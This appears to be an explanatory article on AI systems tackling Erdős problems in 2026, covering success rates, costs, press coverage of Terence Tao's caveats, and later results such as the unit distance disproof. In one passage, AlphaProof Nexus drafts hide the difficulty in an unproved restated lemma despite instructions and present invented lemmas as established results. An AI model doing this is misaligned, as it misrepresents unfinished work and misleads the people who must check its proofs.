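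Of the four problems with new results, Aletheia completely solved 652 and 1051 but answered only one of several questions in each of 654 and 1040. For five of the nine older results, Aletheia identified the published solution. For the other four, it wrote out a solution, and people later found one already in the literature.

The success rate depends on what is counted. New results make up 0.6 percent of the 700 problems, and all 13 meaningful answers make up 1.9 percent. Of the answers that were graded, 31.5 percent were technically correct. Jiang and colleagues argue that 13 out of 700 isn't a rate of successful proofs, because it counts literature searches as successes and because nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

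The number of new solutions also fell as people searched harder for earlier ones. The team at one point counted nine. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper with five, and the revision of 5 February 2026 has four. Feng and colleagues attribute every reduction to questions about earlier literature, not to mathematical errors.

Experts also sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, which justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four thought this was acceptable, and one thought it was too vague to count as a proof. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses an answer from a later run.

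Aletheia's results probably understate what AI could do at the time. The team did not grade the 488 answers that failed the automatic check, and some of them may have been correct. By early February, other AI users had found new solutions to at least six problems that Aletheia had not solved: 205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729. Problem 728, at least, was not a fair test, because its wording was still vague when Aletheia tried it.

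### AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements

In May 2026, a different Google DeepMind team published *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The team ran AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, on all 353 open Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in a public collection.

The system starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof and uses Lean's error messages to correct mistakes. The draft can still contain gaps, which the system can pass to AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind prover that specializes in competition problems.

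Ten copies of this process run together and share their unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks the drafts by how plausible, clear and original they seem, and the system uses the rankings to choose which to develop. A problem counts as solved only when Lean accepts a proof with no gaps. The team stopped the search on each problem after 3,000 model sessions.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353, or 2.5 percent, and failed about 38 times for each success. The nine results belong to seven numbered problems on Bloom's list, because problems 12 and 741 each contributed two parts. For problems 138 and 26, the system proved variants of the main question, and Erdős had not posed the variant of 26.

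Lean removed the need to sort through wrong proofs, but people still had to check that each statement matched the intended question. One example is problem 125, which comes from the same 1996 paper as problem 124. The question is whether a positive share of whole numbers can be written as the sum of a number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and a number with only those digits in base 4. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for a version that used the ordinary definition of density, under which a set has no density if its share of the whole numbers up to N doesn't approach a limit as N grows. The team then changed the statement to use lower density, roughly the lowest level to which that share keeps returning, and the system solved that version too.

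AlphaProof Nexus's success rate was more than four times Aletheia's rate for new results, but the two aren't directly comparable. AlphaProof Nexus used a newer model, and its problems already had precise statements. However, AI users had solved some of the easiest problems before it ran.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-ranked drafts for a random sample of the problems that the system failed to solve. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the original problem, even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as established results. Both kinds of draft could look like nearly finished proofs to someone who did not check the gaps.

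### The counts on Tao's wiki

Tao's wiki doesn't record how many problems people have tried. In mid-January 2026, it listed eight autonomous results and six that built on earlier research. By February, it marked about 100 problems as solved with AI help, mostly through literature searches. Scientific American counted "at least two cases" in which a model had written an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

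The wiki is no longer updated, and its last figures are from 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues counted the problems in each category, of which these are the main ones:

| Contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, with no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, with comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on earlier work already known | 37 |
| Collaboration in which people played a significant part | 116 |
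| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |

"AI alone" here means the wiki labels the human contribution as not significant. One problem can appear in several categories, so adding the rows would count some problems more than once. The entries also include partial, incorrect and unverified results.

For these reasons, the 57 problems in the top row are not all confirmed solutions, and dividing 57 by the number of open problems would not give a success rate. A growth rate calculated from the eight problems in January may also be unreliable, because entries on the wiki move when somebody finds earlier work, as happened with problem 281, and the later count may use slightly different categories. Still, a rise this large probably reflects better models and more attempts as well as changes in record keeping.

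Problems changed status less often before the AI proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five or six a month. In the roughly four months to early February, about 100 changed status with AI help, or around 25 a month. But some of the changes in both periods came from finding old solutions. The site also gained comment threads and many new visitors, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase.

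The number of open problems fell much more slowly. Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 in October 2025, and there were still 652 in August 2026 because Bloom had added more than 100 problems to the site in between.

### Rates per problem, per attempt and per dollar

A success rate can mean the share of problems solved or the share of attempts that succeed. The two rates are the same if a model tries every problem once. If it tries each problem several times, it can solve more of them without getting better at mathematics.

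Suppose a list has 600 problems, and a model has a one in ten chance of solving each of the ten easiest on any attempt and no chance of solving the others. Each attempt costs $20.

| | One attempt per problem | Ten attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total attempts | 600 | 6,000 |
| Problems solved, on average | 1 | 6.5 |
| Share of problems solved | 0.17% | 1.1% |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.17% | 0.17% |
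| Total cost | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Total cost divided by problems solved | $12,000 | about $18,400 |
| Amount spent on each solved problem alone | $20 | $200 |

Ten times as many attempts solve only 6.5 times as many problems, because some attempts solve a problem that another attempt has already solved. The bottom two rows differ even more. A company could accurately report that it spent $200 on each problem it solved, even though its total spending, including failed attempts, was about $18,400 per solution.

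The "few hundred dollars" per problem for AlphaProof Nexus is the lower kind of figure because it is based only on problems that had already been solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimated costs by running several versions of their system on the nine solved problems. The simplest version, which has neither AlphaProof nor the shared pool of drafts, made 100 attempts at each problem. They grouped the attempts into batches of up to ten and counted a batch as a success if any attempt in it worked. Larger batches succeeded more often, but with diminishing returns, and the average cost included only the successful batches.

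The simplest version eventually solved all nine problems. But the team chose those nine because the full system had already solved them, so the result doesn't show how many of the 353 the simplest version would have solved.

Averaging only over successes can also hide complete failure. *h1* (2026), a paper on another theorem-proving system, calculates costs the same way. All 16 of that system's runs on problem 125 timed out, so its cost for the problem is "undefined", even though the runs used computing time.

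Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their costs leave out most of the search, and that finding the solvable problems was "a significant computational investment". They don't give the total. If the system had spent $300 on each of the 353 problems, it would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The real figure may well be higher, because the failed searches ran to the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom reach a similar figure for their harder set of problems, where $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate come to roughly $10,000 per solution.

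None of these figures includes people's time. Feng and colleagues point out that those who say AI is speeding up science tend to cite the cases where it was faster than a person. Such claims leave out the hours experts spend reading wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions to the problems AI does solve. For Aletheia, that work included grading 137 flawed answers to find four new results.

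## How did news coverage use Tao's description?

Tao said that the January proofs marked a milestone and that the problems they solved were among the easier ones on the list. Some articles led with the milestone and mentioned the caveat late or not at all. A sample of about a dozen articles shows how the wording changed between Tao's posts and the headlines, but not how often the press as a whole reported his description accurately.

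### The post that people quoted out of context

Tao announced the solution of problem 728 in one long sentence. He followed the words "more or less autonomously" with several qualifications, including the feedback on the first attempt, the reconstructed question and the similar results people had located. A reporter who needs a short quotation will probably use only the first few words and omit the qualifications.

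Tao later added a note that people had quoted parts of his text "out of context" and pointed readers to the caveats on his wiki. He didn't name the people or the passages, so he may have meant reporters, companies or social media users. The note is about how far one can draw "broader conclusions" about AI's mathematical abilities from the Erdős problems, which suggests that the quotations had made one result look like evidence about its abilities across mathematics.

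On 5 March he added another note, about the similarity to Pomerance's paper. By then the first news articles were nearly two months old.

### Headlines and caveats

On 12 January, eWeek covered problem 397 under the headline "GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem". The article opens by describing problems so hard that they have "stumped mathematicians for decades", then lists three reasons to call the solution a milestone. It mentions Tao's view that these were the lowest-hanging fruit only after that, introducing it with "The catch?" The article includes both of Tao's statements, but the second is hard to reconcile with the opening, because problems that have stumped experts for decades can't usually be solved with standard techniques.

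The 30-year figure is also odd, since Erdős and Graham published the problem in 1980. eWeek may be counting from Erdős's death in 1996, which the article mentions. At the end, eWeek advises readers to try AI on their own field's "Erdős problems", meaning the "nagging challenges everyone knows about, but nobody's solved". The January problems were nearly the opposite, since hardly anyone had thought about them.

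The Decoder put the caution in its headline on problem 728, where Tao "warns the win says more about speed than difficulty". The article goes through the wiki's caveats one by one and gives the fullest account of them in the sample. The headline is slightly misleading, though, because Tao was interested in how fast a proof could be written and rewritten, and many readers would think he meant how fast one could be found. In its headline on problem 281, The Decoder again qualified the success, adding that "most attempts still fail".

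*OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes* (Çelebi, 2026), an article on the technology site Dataconomy, leads with how quickly the model found a proof. It describes problem 397 as a test of "high-level" mathematics and the proof as original. Tao's remark that many obscure Erdős problems have straightforward solutions comes in the sixth of eight paragraphs. Çelebi also reports that, while working on the problem, the model found a 2013 MathOverflow post in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies solved a similar one. The final proof differed from Elkies's and was more complete. The article doesn't mention the Chinese olympiad test question, which was even closer to problem 397 and makes the 15 minutes sound much less remarkable.

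In February, Scientific American asked in its headline whether AI was about to revolutionize mathematics and answered "It depends". The line below the headline called the solved problems "minor". The article cites Tao's wiki for its figures but quotes other mathematicians for its caveats. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that a solution to one of these problems won't necessarily have broader implications. Litt said, "Every individual result has been vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet." In The Atlantic that month, Tao gave the caveat himself, calling the solutions "cheap wins".

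Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) condenses Scientific American's story into three short paragraphs and loses much of its caution. The text still mentions the literature searches, but the headline's "tens of unsolved math problems" includes those whose answers were rediscovered. Semafor also dropped the word "minor". Its example of an Erdős conjecture is that 4/n is a sum of three unit fractions (fractions such as 1/2 or 1/7) for every integer n ≥ 2. This is one of his most famous conjectures, and AI had not solved it.

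*The Democratization of Discovery* (2026), an article on an AI news site, retells a New Scientist report on the amateurs who used GPT-5.2. It describes "shockwaves" in academic mathematics and concludes that AI has "effectively dismantled" the barrier to high-level research. AI had made it easier to produce a possible proof, but people with more training still had to check whether the proofs were correct and new.

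In April, Quanta Magazine ran a bold headline, "The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived". Near the top, the article says that "no single new result is a world-beating breakthrough". Tao's remark about low-hanging fruit appears much later, with a warning about "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". These caveats are compatible with the headline because the article is mainly about how mathematicians work. Litt told the magazine that AI was changing how they work even by solving easy problems, and Tao expected mathematicians to start studying thousands of problems at once.

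| Article | Main point of the headline | Caveat about difficulty or significance |
|---|---|---|
| eWeek, 12 January | AI solved a 30-year-old problem | After the list of reasons to call it a milestone |
| The Decoder on problem 728, January | AI solved a problem, but Tao urges caution | In the headline, then at length |
| The Decoder on problem 281, January | AI solved another problem, but most attempts fail | In the second paragraph |
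| Çelebi, 19 January | AI solved a problem in 15 minutes | In the sixth of eight paragraphs |
| Scientific American, February | Whether AI will revolutionize mathematics "depends" | Directly below the headline |
| Semafor, 13 February | AI solved tens of unsolved problems | None |
| Quanta Magazine, April | A revolution has arrived | Near the top, with Tao's remark much later |

### How "old" came to mean "difficult"

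The most common distortion in the sample is treating a problem's age as evidence that people had tried and failed to solve it. Problem 281 dates from 1980, so it was about 45 years old. But Okonkwo, in *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, writes that for 45 years it "remained unresolved in the database, waiting for a solution", although Bloom didn't start the database until 2023. Later in the article, Okonkwo explains that two older theorems had made the problem "almost a trivial corollary", which undermines the headline.

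In the same article, Okonkwo quotes Tao as calling the result "the clearest first-of-its-kind result", but Tao had called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The quote may have been translated into another language and back, losing the "perhaps". The headline also includes the phrase "No Errors Found", although Tao had been talking mainly about the kinds of mistakes he would have expected from earlier models. His warnings about reporting bias and easy problems come near the end, under the subheading "The Bias in the Headlines".

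Semafor makes a similar leap when it says that since Erdős's death "scientists have tried to prove or disprove" his conjectures. That is true of the famous ones but doubtful for problem 728, which didn't have a sound statement until a few months before the proof. Yet *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a web summary that takes its title from Tao's post, states that the problem "had resisted proof for decades". The summary also credits Tao with using Aristotle to construct the proof and providing the mathematical insight. But Barreto ran the tools, and Tao had credited the AI with solving the problem more or less on its own.

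In an earlier example, Business Insider wrote that the AI company Axiom said it had solved two Erdős problems that "eluded mathematicians for decades". The mathematical physicist John Baez looked into the problems and called this misleading. He admitted that he himself should have checked more carefully before publishing an article with "rather dramatic conclusions", so the mistake was not limited to reporters without mathematical training.

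"Eluded", "stumped" and "resisted" all suggest that people tried to solve the problems. A problem's age doesn't show whether anyone did, but it is an easy number to put in a headline, and there is no equally simple figure for neglect. In April, Scientific American also cited a problem's age when it announced that an amateur had solved "a 60-year-old math problem". Capable mathematicians had tried and failed to solve that one, problem 1196, but someone who read only the headlines couldn't have told that it differed from the January problems in this way.

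### What the companies said

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, promoted the solution of problem 281 on X on 18 January. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* (2026), he wrote that nobody had identified a prior solution and that Tao considered the case perhaps the most unambiguous so far. This was more careful than Weil's claim in October, since it said only that a search had found nothing. But the article's opening sentence describes a solution "without any prior human solutions", which implies that none existed. KoishiChan's discovery of the older route showed that this was wrong.

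The Blockchain.News article includes Tao's praise but omits his post from the day before, in which he said the successes were concentrated among the easy problems. It then discusses business opportunities in drug discovery and logistics, but a proof about congruence classes provides little support for these.

OpenAI writes on its page about GPT-5.2 for science and mathematics that its models regularly contribute solutions to questions that are "previously unsolved—and increasingly subtle". "Subtle" gives a very different impression from Tao's "lowest hanging fruit", though OpenAI's claim isn't specifically about Erdős problems, and a question can be both subtle and easy for the right specialist.

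Harmonic also had a stake in the results, because its system Aristotle wrote the Lean proofs. When Aristotle solved the easier version of problem 124, Tenev predicted that mathematical superintelligence would "dramatically accelerate progress in mathematics and all dependent fields". Mindplex printed his prediction alongside Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

In January, Harmonic's founder Tudor Achim made a more modest argument, which Çelebi quotes. He said that the number of solved problems mattered less than the fact that mathematicians and computer science professors were using the tools, adding that "these people have reputations to protect". Their willingness to say publicly that they use the tools is some evidence that the tools are useful. But Tao's reputation gives as much weight to his caveats as to his praise, so an announcement that quotes only the praise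 misrepresents his opinion.

The companies benefited from the publicity even when other people had found the solutions. In August, Quanta Magazine called the problems "a series of PR coups" for the largest technology companies. It also reported Bloom's surprise that, before OpenAI's unit distance result in May, most of the new solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models.

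### From a caveat to a category

Some later accounts made clear that Tao was comparing the solved problems with the rest of the list. The Rényi Institute, a mathematics institute in Budapest, reported in a February news item, *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026), that AI had solved several problems that Tao describes as "easier".

From April onward, reporters increasingly contrasted the January results with newer ones. Scientific American's coverage of problem 1196 said that many earlier AI solutions had "turned out to be less original than they appeared", but that the new one was different. Castelvecchi (2026) made the same contrast in May in a Nature feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writing that some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions rehashed techniques from the existing literature. Litt told Castelvecchi that problem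 1196 was "reasonably interesting", unlike the previous examples, but he also thought the skeptics were wrong about AI's future potential.

In September, Epoch AI distinguished between the first open problems that AI solved and "the first unequivocal 'wow' moment", both of which involved Erdős problems. By then it was settled that the January proofs were an early step. That made Tao's caveat easier to include, since a reporter could call the old results easy and still have an exciting story about the new ones.

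Quanta Magazine's August article, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, does not use Tao's metaphor. It says that problem 333 was not particularly important and that the problems vary widely in difficulty. It also says that nobody could find an earlier proof of the result for problem 728. This is accurate, but it leaves out how close Pomerance had come to that result.

In November 2026, Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, included the January proofs in a survey of AI for mathematics, under the heading "Math competitions and low-hanging Erdős problems". The same section covers the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Liu writes that the Erdős problems are "generally regarded as low-hanging fruit" and describes problem 728 as open but minor. Liu cites Tao's wiki as a record of AI contributions but doesn't credit him with the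 phrase, which had become a common description.

Liu puts the four Erdős problems that Aletheia solved under the next heading, "Combinatorics and small research results". By Tao's standard they belong with the January problems, since Feng and colleagues had concluded that the questions Aletheia settled were obscure rather than difficult. Liu lists them with Aletheia's other work from February, which included a research paper in arithmetic geometry, so a problem's heading depends partly on which system solved it and when.

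## When did AI solve harder Erdős problems, and how did Tao's view change?

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, which specialists had tried and failed to solve. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known questions. In October, OpenAI published solutions to many of the problems that Bloom had picked out as the hardest on his list. In January, Tao had distinguished the easy problems that AI could solve from the typical ones that it couldn't, but by September he thought there was no clear boundary.

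### Problem 1196 and sets of large numbers

In a March interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tao said that AI tools excelled at breadth and people at depth. A few weeks later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are primitive, and so are the numbers from 101 to 200. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. He proved in 1935 that this total can't exceed a fixed limit, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis that the primes have the largest total, about 1.64.

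Problem 1196 is a 1966 conjecture by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. They expected that if every member is at least x, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. No limit below 1 is possible, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2ᵏ, and their total approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture but only lowered the limit to about 1.399.

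Liam Price knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on what Scientific American calls "an idle Monday afternoon". The model produced a proof from a single prompt. Lichtman said the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out its main idea.

### The von Mangoldt identity

The main idea is to use a standard formula about prime powers. The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. If you add up Λ(q) for all the divisors q of a number n, you get log n. For n = 12, Λ is nonzero only at the divisors 2, 4 and 3, so the sum is log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

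*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives several versions of the proof, one of which resembles water flowing through a network of pipes. Each number n passes on a total of 1/(n log n) to smaller numbers, and the share that goes to n/q is Λ(q)/log n. These shares add up to 1. For example, 12 sends about 28 percent of its flow to 6, 28 percent to 3 and 44 percent to 4. The flow that n receives from its multiples very nearly equals the flow it passes on.

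Now take a finite primitive set A whose members are all at least x, and collect all the divisors of its members that are also at least x. This collection contains A but no larger multiple of any member of A, because otherwise one member would divide another. All the flow into each member of A therefore comes from outside the collection, and these flows add up to about the total in the conjecture.

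The same amount must flow out again, apart from small imbalances. It can leave the collection only by passing from a number at least x to one below x. Each number m below x receives about 1/(m log x) from above, and the sum of 1/m for all m up to x is about log x. The total flow across x is therefore about 1, and the total for A can't be much more than that. The imbalances add at most a constant divided by log x, which shrinks to zero as the conjecture requires. An infinite set has the same upper bound because every finite part of it does.

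Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that together they had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". According to Alexeev and colleagues, the usual first move amounts to sending all the flow from n to n divided by its largest prime factor, so 12 would send everything to 4. They find this rule implicit in much of the work since Erdős's 1935 paper. The rule applies to a wider class of sets than the primitive ones. In that class, the total can be about 1.78 even when all the numbers are large, so the rule alone could not have given a limit of 1.

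So Problem 1196 was not neglected, but Tao also said it was "maybe easier than expected" and that there had been some kind of mental block. Daniel Litt, who had called the earlier results overhyped, found this one reasonably interesting.

In March, Tao had complained that failed AI attempts left nothing for others to build on, but this proof led to further results. The paper, by Tao, Price, Barreto and five others, uses the method to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes and to prove a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. GPT-5.4 Pro proved another 1966 conjecture, problem 1217, in a similar run, and the paper credits OpenAI's models with help on several of the other proofs. The method doesn't seem to work for problem 143, where the members of the set need not be whole numbers and there is no obvious substitute for divisibility. Tao said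 that mathematicians had found "a new way to think about large numbers" but that its long-term significance was still unclear.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 16 April, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems. The earlier AI solutions had given some people the impression that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them, and he wanted to correct it. The list included the unit distance problem, and OpenAI announced a solution to it on 20 May.

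Erdős wanted to place n points in a plane with as many pairs as possible exactly one unit apart. He used a square grid in which one distance occurs in many directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If you shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, each such point has 16 others exactly one unit away. With larger and better chosen distances, the number of unit pairs grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

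Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could beat that. The best proven limit, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3). In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplify the AI proof and give their opinions of it. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős raised his prize for a proof or disproof from $300 to $500.

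The AI model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit pairs. The construction generalizes Erdős's grid. You can think of the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with members of larger number systems called number fields.

Each member of one of these fields has several positions in the plane, say f of them. The proof takes a grid-like set of members whose positions all lie within a fixed distance of the center, and plots only the first position of each. Suppose u is a member at distance 1 from zero in all f positions. Adding u to another member then moves all f of that member's positions, including the plotted one, by exactly one unit. The more such members u there are, the more pairs of points one unit apart the plot can contain.

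To find enough members u, the proof combines the field's prime factors in many ways. These combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so many share a class, and comparing combinations from the same class produces these members. To keep the number of classes from growing too fast as f increases, the proof uses a sequence of fields from a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved decades earlier.

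The result is a set of at most Cᶠ points with an average of at least cᶠ neighbors each, where C and c are fixed numbers greater than 1. As f grows, the average number of neighbors is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points. Erdős's grid does not reach this growth rate because it uses only one number field.

In the simplified version, the exponent is larger than 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This still disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed excess, however small. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

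### Why the disproof surprised mathematicians

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that no previous AI proof had come close to that standard.

Gowers had at first misheard the news and believed the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He stressed that he was not saying this had happened.

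He also suggested measuring how hard a proof is to find by asking how many hints an expert would need. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalize Erdős's grid. The third, which Gowers got from the mathematician Will Sawin, would be to use a sequence of ever larger number fields. Each hint is short and fairly general, although the first helps more than it seems to because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guessed that an expert would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a closely related Erdős problem, a proof that brought several surprising ideas into the subject.

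Bloom explained why people had missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough of the relevant theory to complete the construction. He credited the AI's success to patience and wide technical knowledge. He was a little less impressed when he learned that the result was a counterexample, since a proof would probably have given geometers powerful new tools.

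Both of the spring results therefore came from neglected approaches to problems that people had already worked on. Everyone had begun problem 1196 with the same move, and most people had tried to prove the unit distance conjecture, which was false. Finding a neglected approach is harder than finding a neglected problem, because a problem's history doesn't show which untried idea will work. But it relies on the same strength Tao had described in March, the ability to try a great many things.

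Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find hard "to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

### Tao's congress lecture

After the disproof, Tao wrote mostly about how mathematicians should work with AI and judge its results. In June he told IEEE Spectrum that he expected a shift to "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines would divide up complex problems, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. On 3 July he published a post explaining the new constructions. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, 2026), a follow-up paper, cites that post.

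At the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, Tao compared the situation with the crisis of the early 20th century, when paradoxes forced mathematicians to reexamine the foundations of their subject. That crisis left mathematics on firmer ground. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* calls the talk cautiously optimistic. If AI can produce many proofs, people still have to check, explain and understand them, so mathematicians can no longer measure their work mainly by how many open problems they solve.

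In the same lecture, Tao said that most of the evidence about AI's abilities had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list the four problems he named:

- **Reporting bias:** most failures still go unannounced.
- **Costs:** they often don't say how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- **Human scaffolding:** without the prompts, nobody can tell how far skilled users guided the model.
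- **Contamination:** some or all of a solution may already be in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

In January, when the problems were obscure, Tao had warned about reporting bias and undiscovered earlier solutions, and both warnings also applied to the new results. There is less doubt about whether a famous problem has already been solved, but solving one doesn't show how many others the model tried.

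### OpenAI's ten results of August

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Two of the results settle three Erdős problems, numbers 146, 180 and 183. Most of the ten concern other parts of mathematics, such as how densely spheres can fill a space with many dimensions.

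Problem 183 is about coloring the lines of a network in which every point is joined to every other. With two colors, six points are enough to force a triangle of a single color. With three colors, it takes 17. The problem is how fast the number of points needed grows with the number of colors, k, and in particular whether it stays below some fixed number to the power k. The model proved that it eventually exceeds every such bound.

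Problems 146 and 180 are about how many lines a network can have without containing certain patterns. Bloom calls the solutions of 146 and 183 a watershed, like the solution of the unit distance problem.

OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000". Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood it as the cost of each. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The formalization leaves little doubt about the proofs, but three of the four problems in Tao's lecture, those about failures, costs and prompts, remained at least partly unresolved.

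Quanta Magazine reported the same month that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get other work done. Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős partly to answer Tao's criticisms. They fixed the list of problems in advance, gave every model the same budget, used no human guidance and reported every result, including failures. The problems they chose were still open, so no model could have seen a complete solution.

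Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. The selection includes many problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades, and seven of them are about Sidon sets. Bloom says the selection reflects his tastes.

The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures come from a single problem, which is to find the fewest colors needed to color the whole plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture.

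A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can write and test code, search an offline collection of mathematics papers and hand tasks to copies of itself, but it has no internet access. To succeed, it must write a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. This is harder than finding an argument, because a model may find the right one but use up its budget before formalizing it.

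Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3 percent. Four models solved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.

Astra's attempts had a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the team used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that ran to the limit actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's actual prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

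They also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Together with the original run, these produced solutions to five of the 68:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved a conjecture on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved a conjecture on coloring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
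| 126 | Proved a conjecture on the primes that divide sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved that a network with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved a conjecture on how many lines a network can have without a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 has the longest history. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ are one example, but some sets have a smaller largest number. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and only goes up to 7, while the first four powers of two go up to 8.

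Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier examples had brought this fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough. Its argument builds a series of matrices, or square arrays of numbers, with special properties. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom found it more natural to describe the construction using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

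Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried them, sometimes by a different argument, so its success on those two was not luck. If each model had tried each problem only once, the difference between two solutions and none could easily have been luck. The team also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures without solving any. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

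Epoch AI concluded that important AI results were "real but still fairly uncommon". In January, Tao estimated that AI could solve one or two percent of the open problems, most of them obscure. By September, one model could solve, without human help, a slightly larger share of the problems Bloom considered hardest and most interesting.

### September: no clear frontier

By early September, OpenAI had also used an unreleased model to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In March, Tao had compared open problems to a dark mountain range where AI could get over only the lowest walls. On 8 September, he wrote that AI had flattened the difficulty landscape in many areas of mathematics, so much that it was hard to tell where the interesting problems were.

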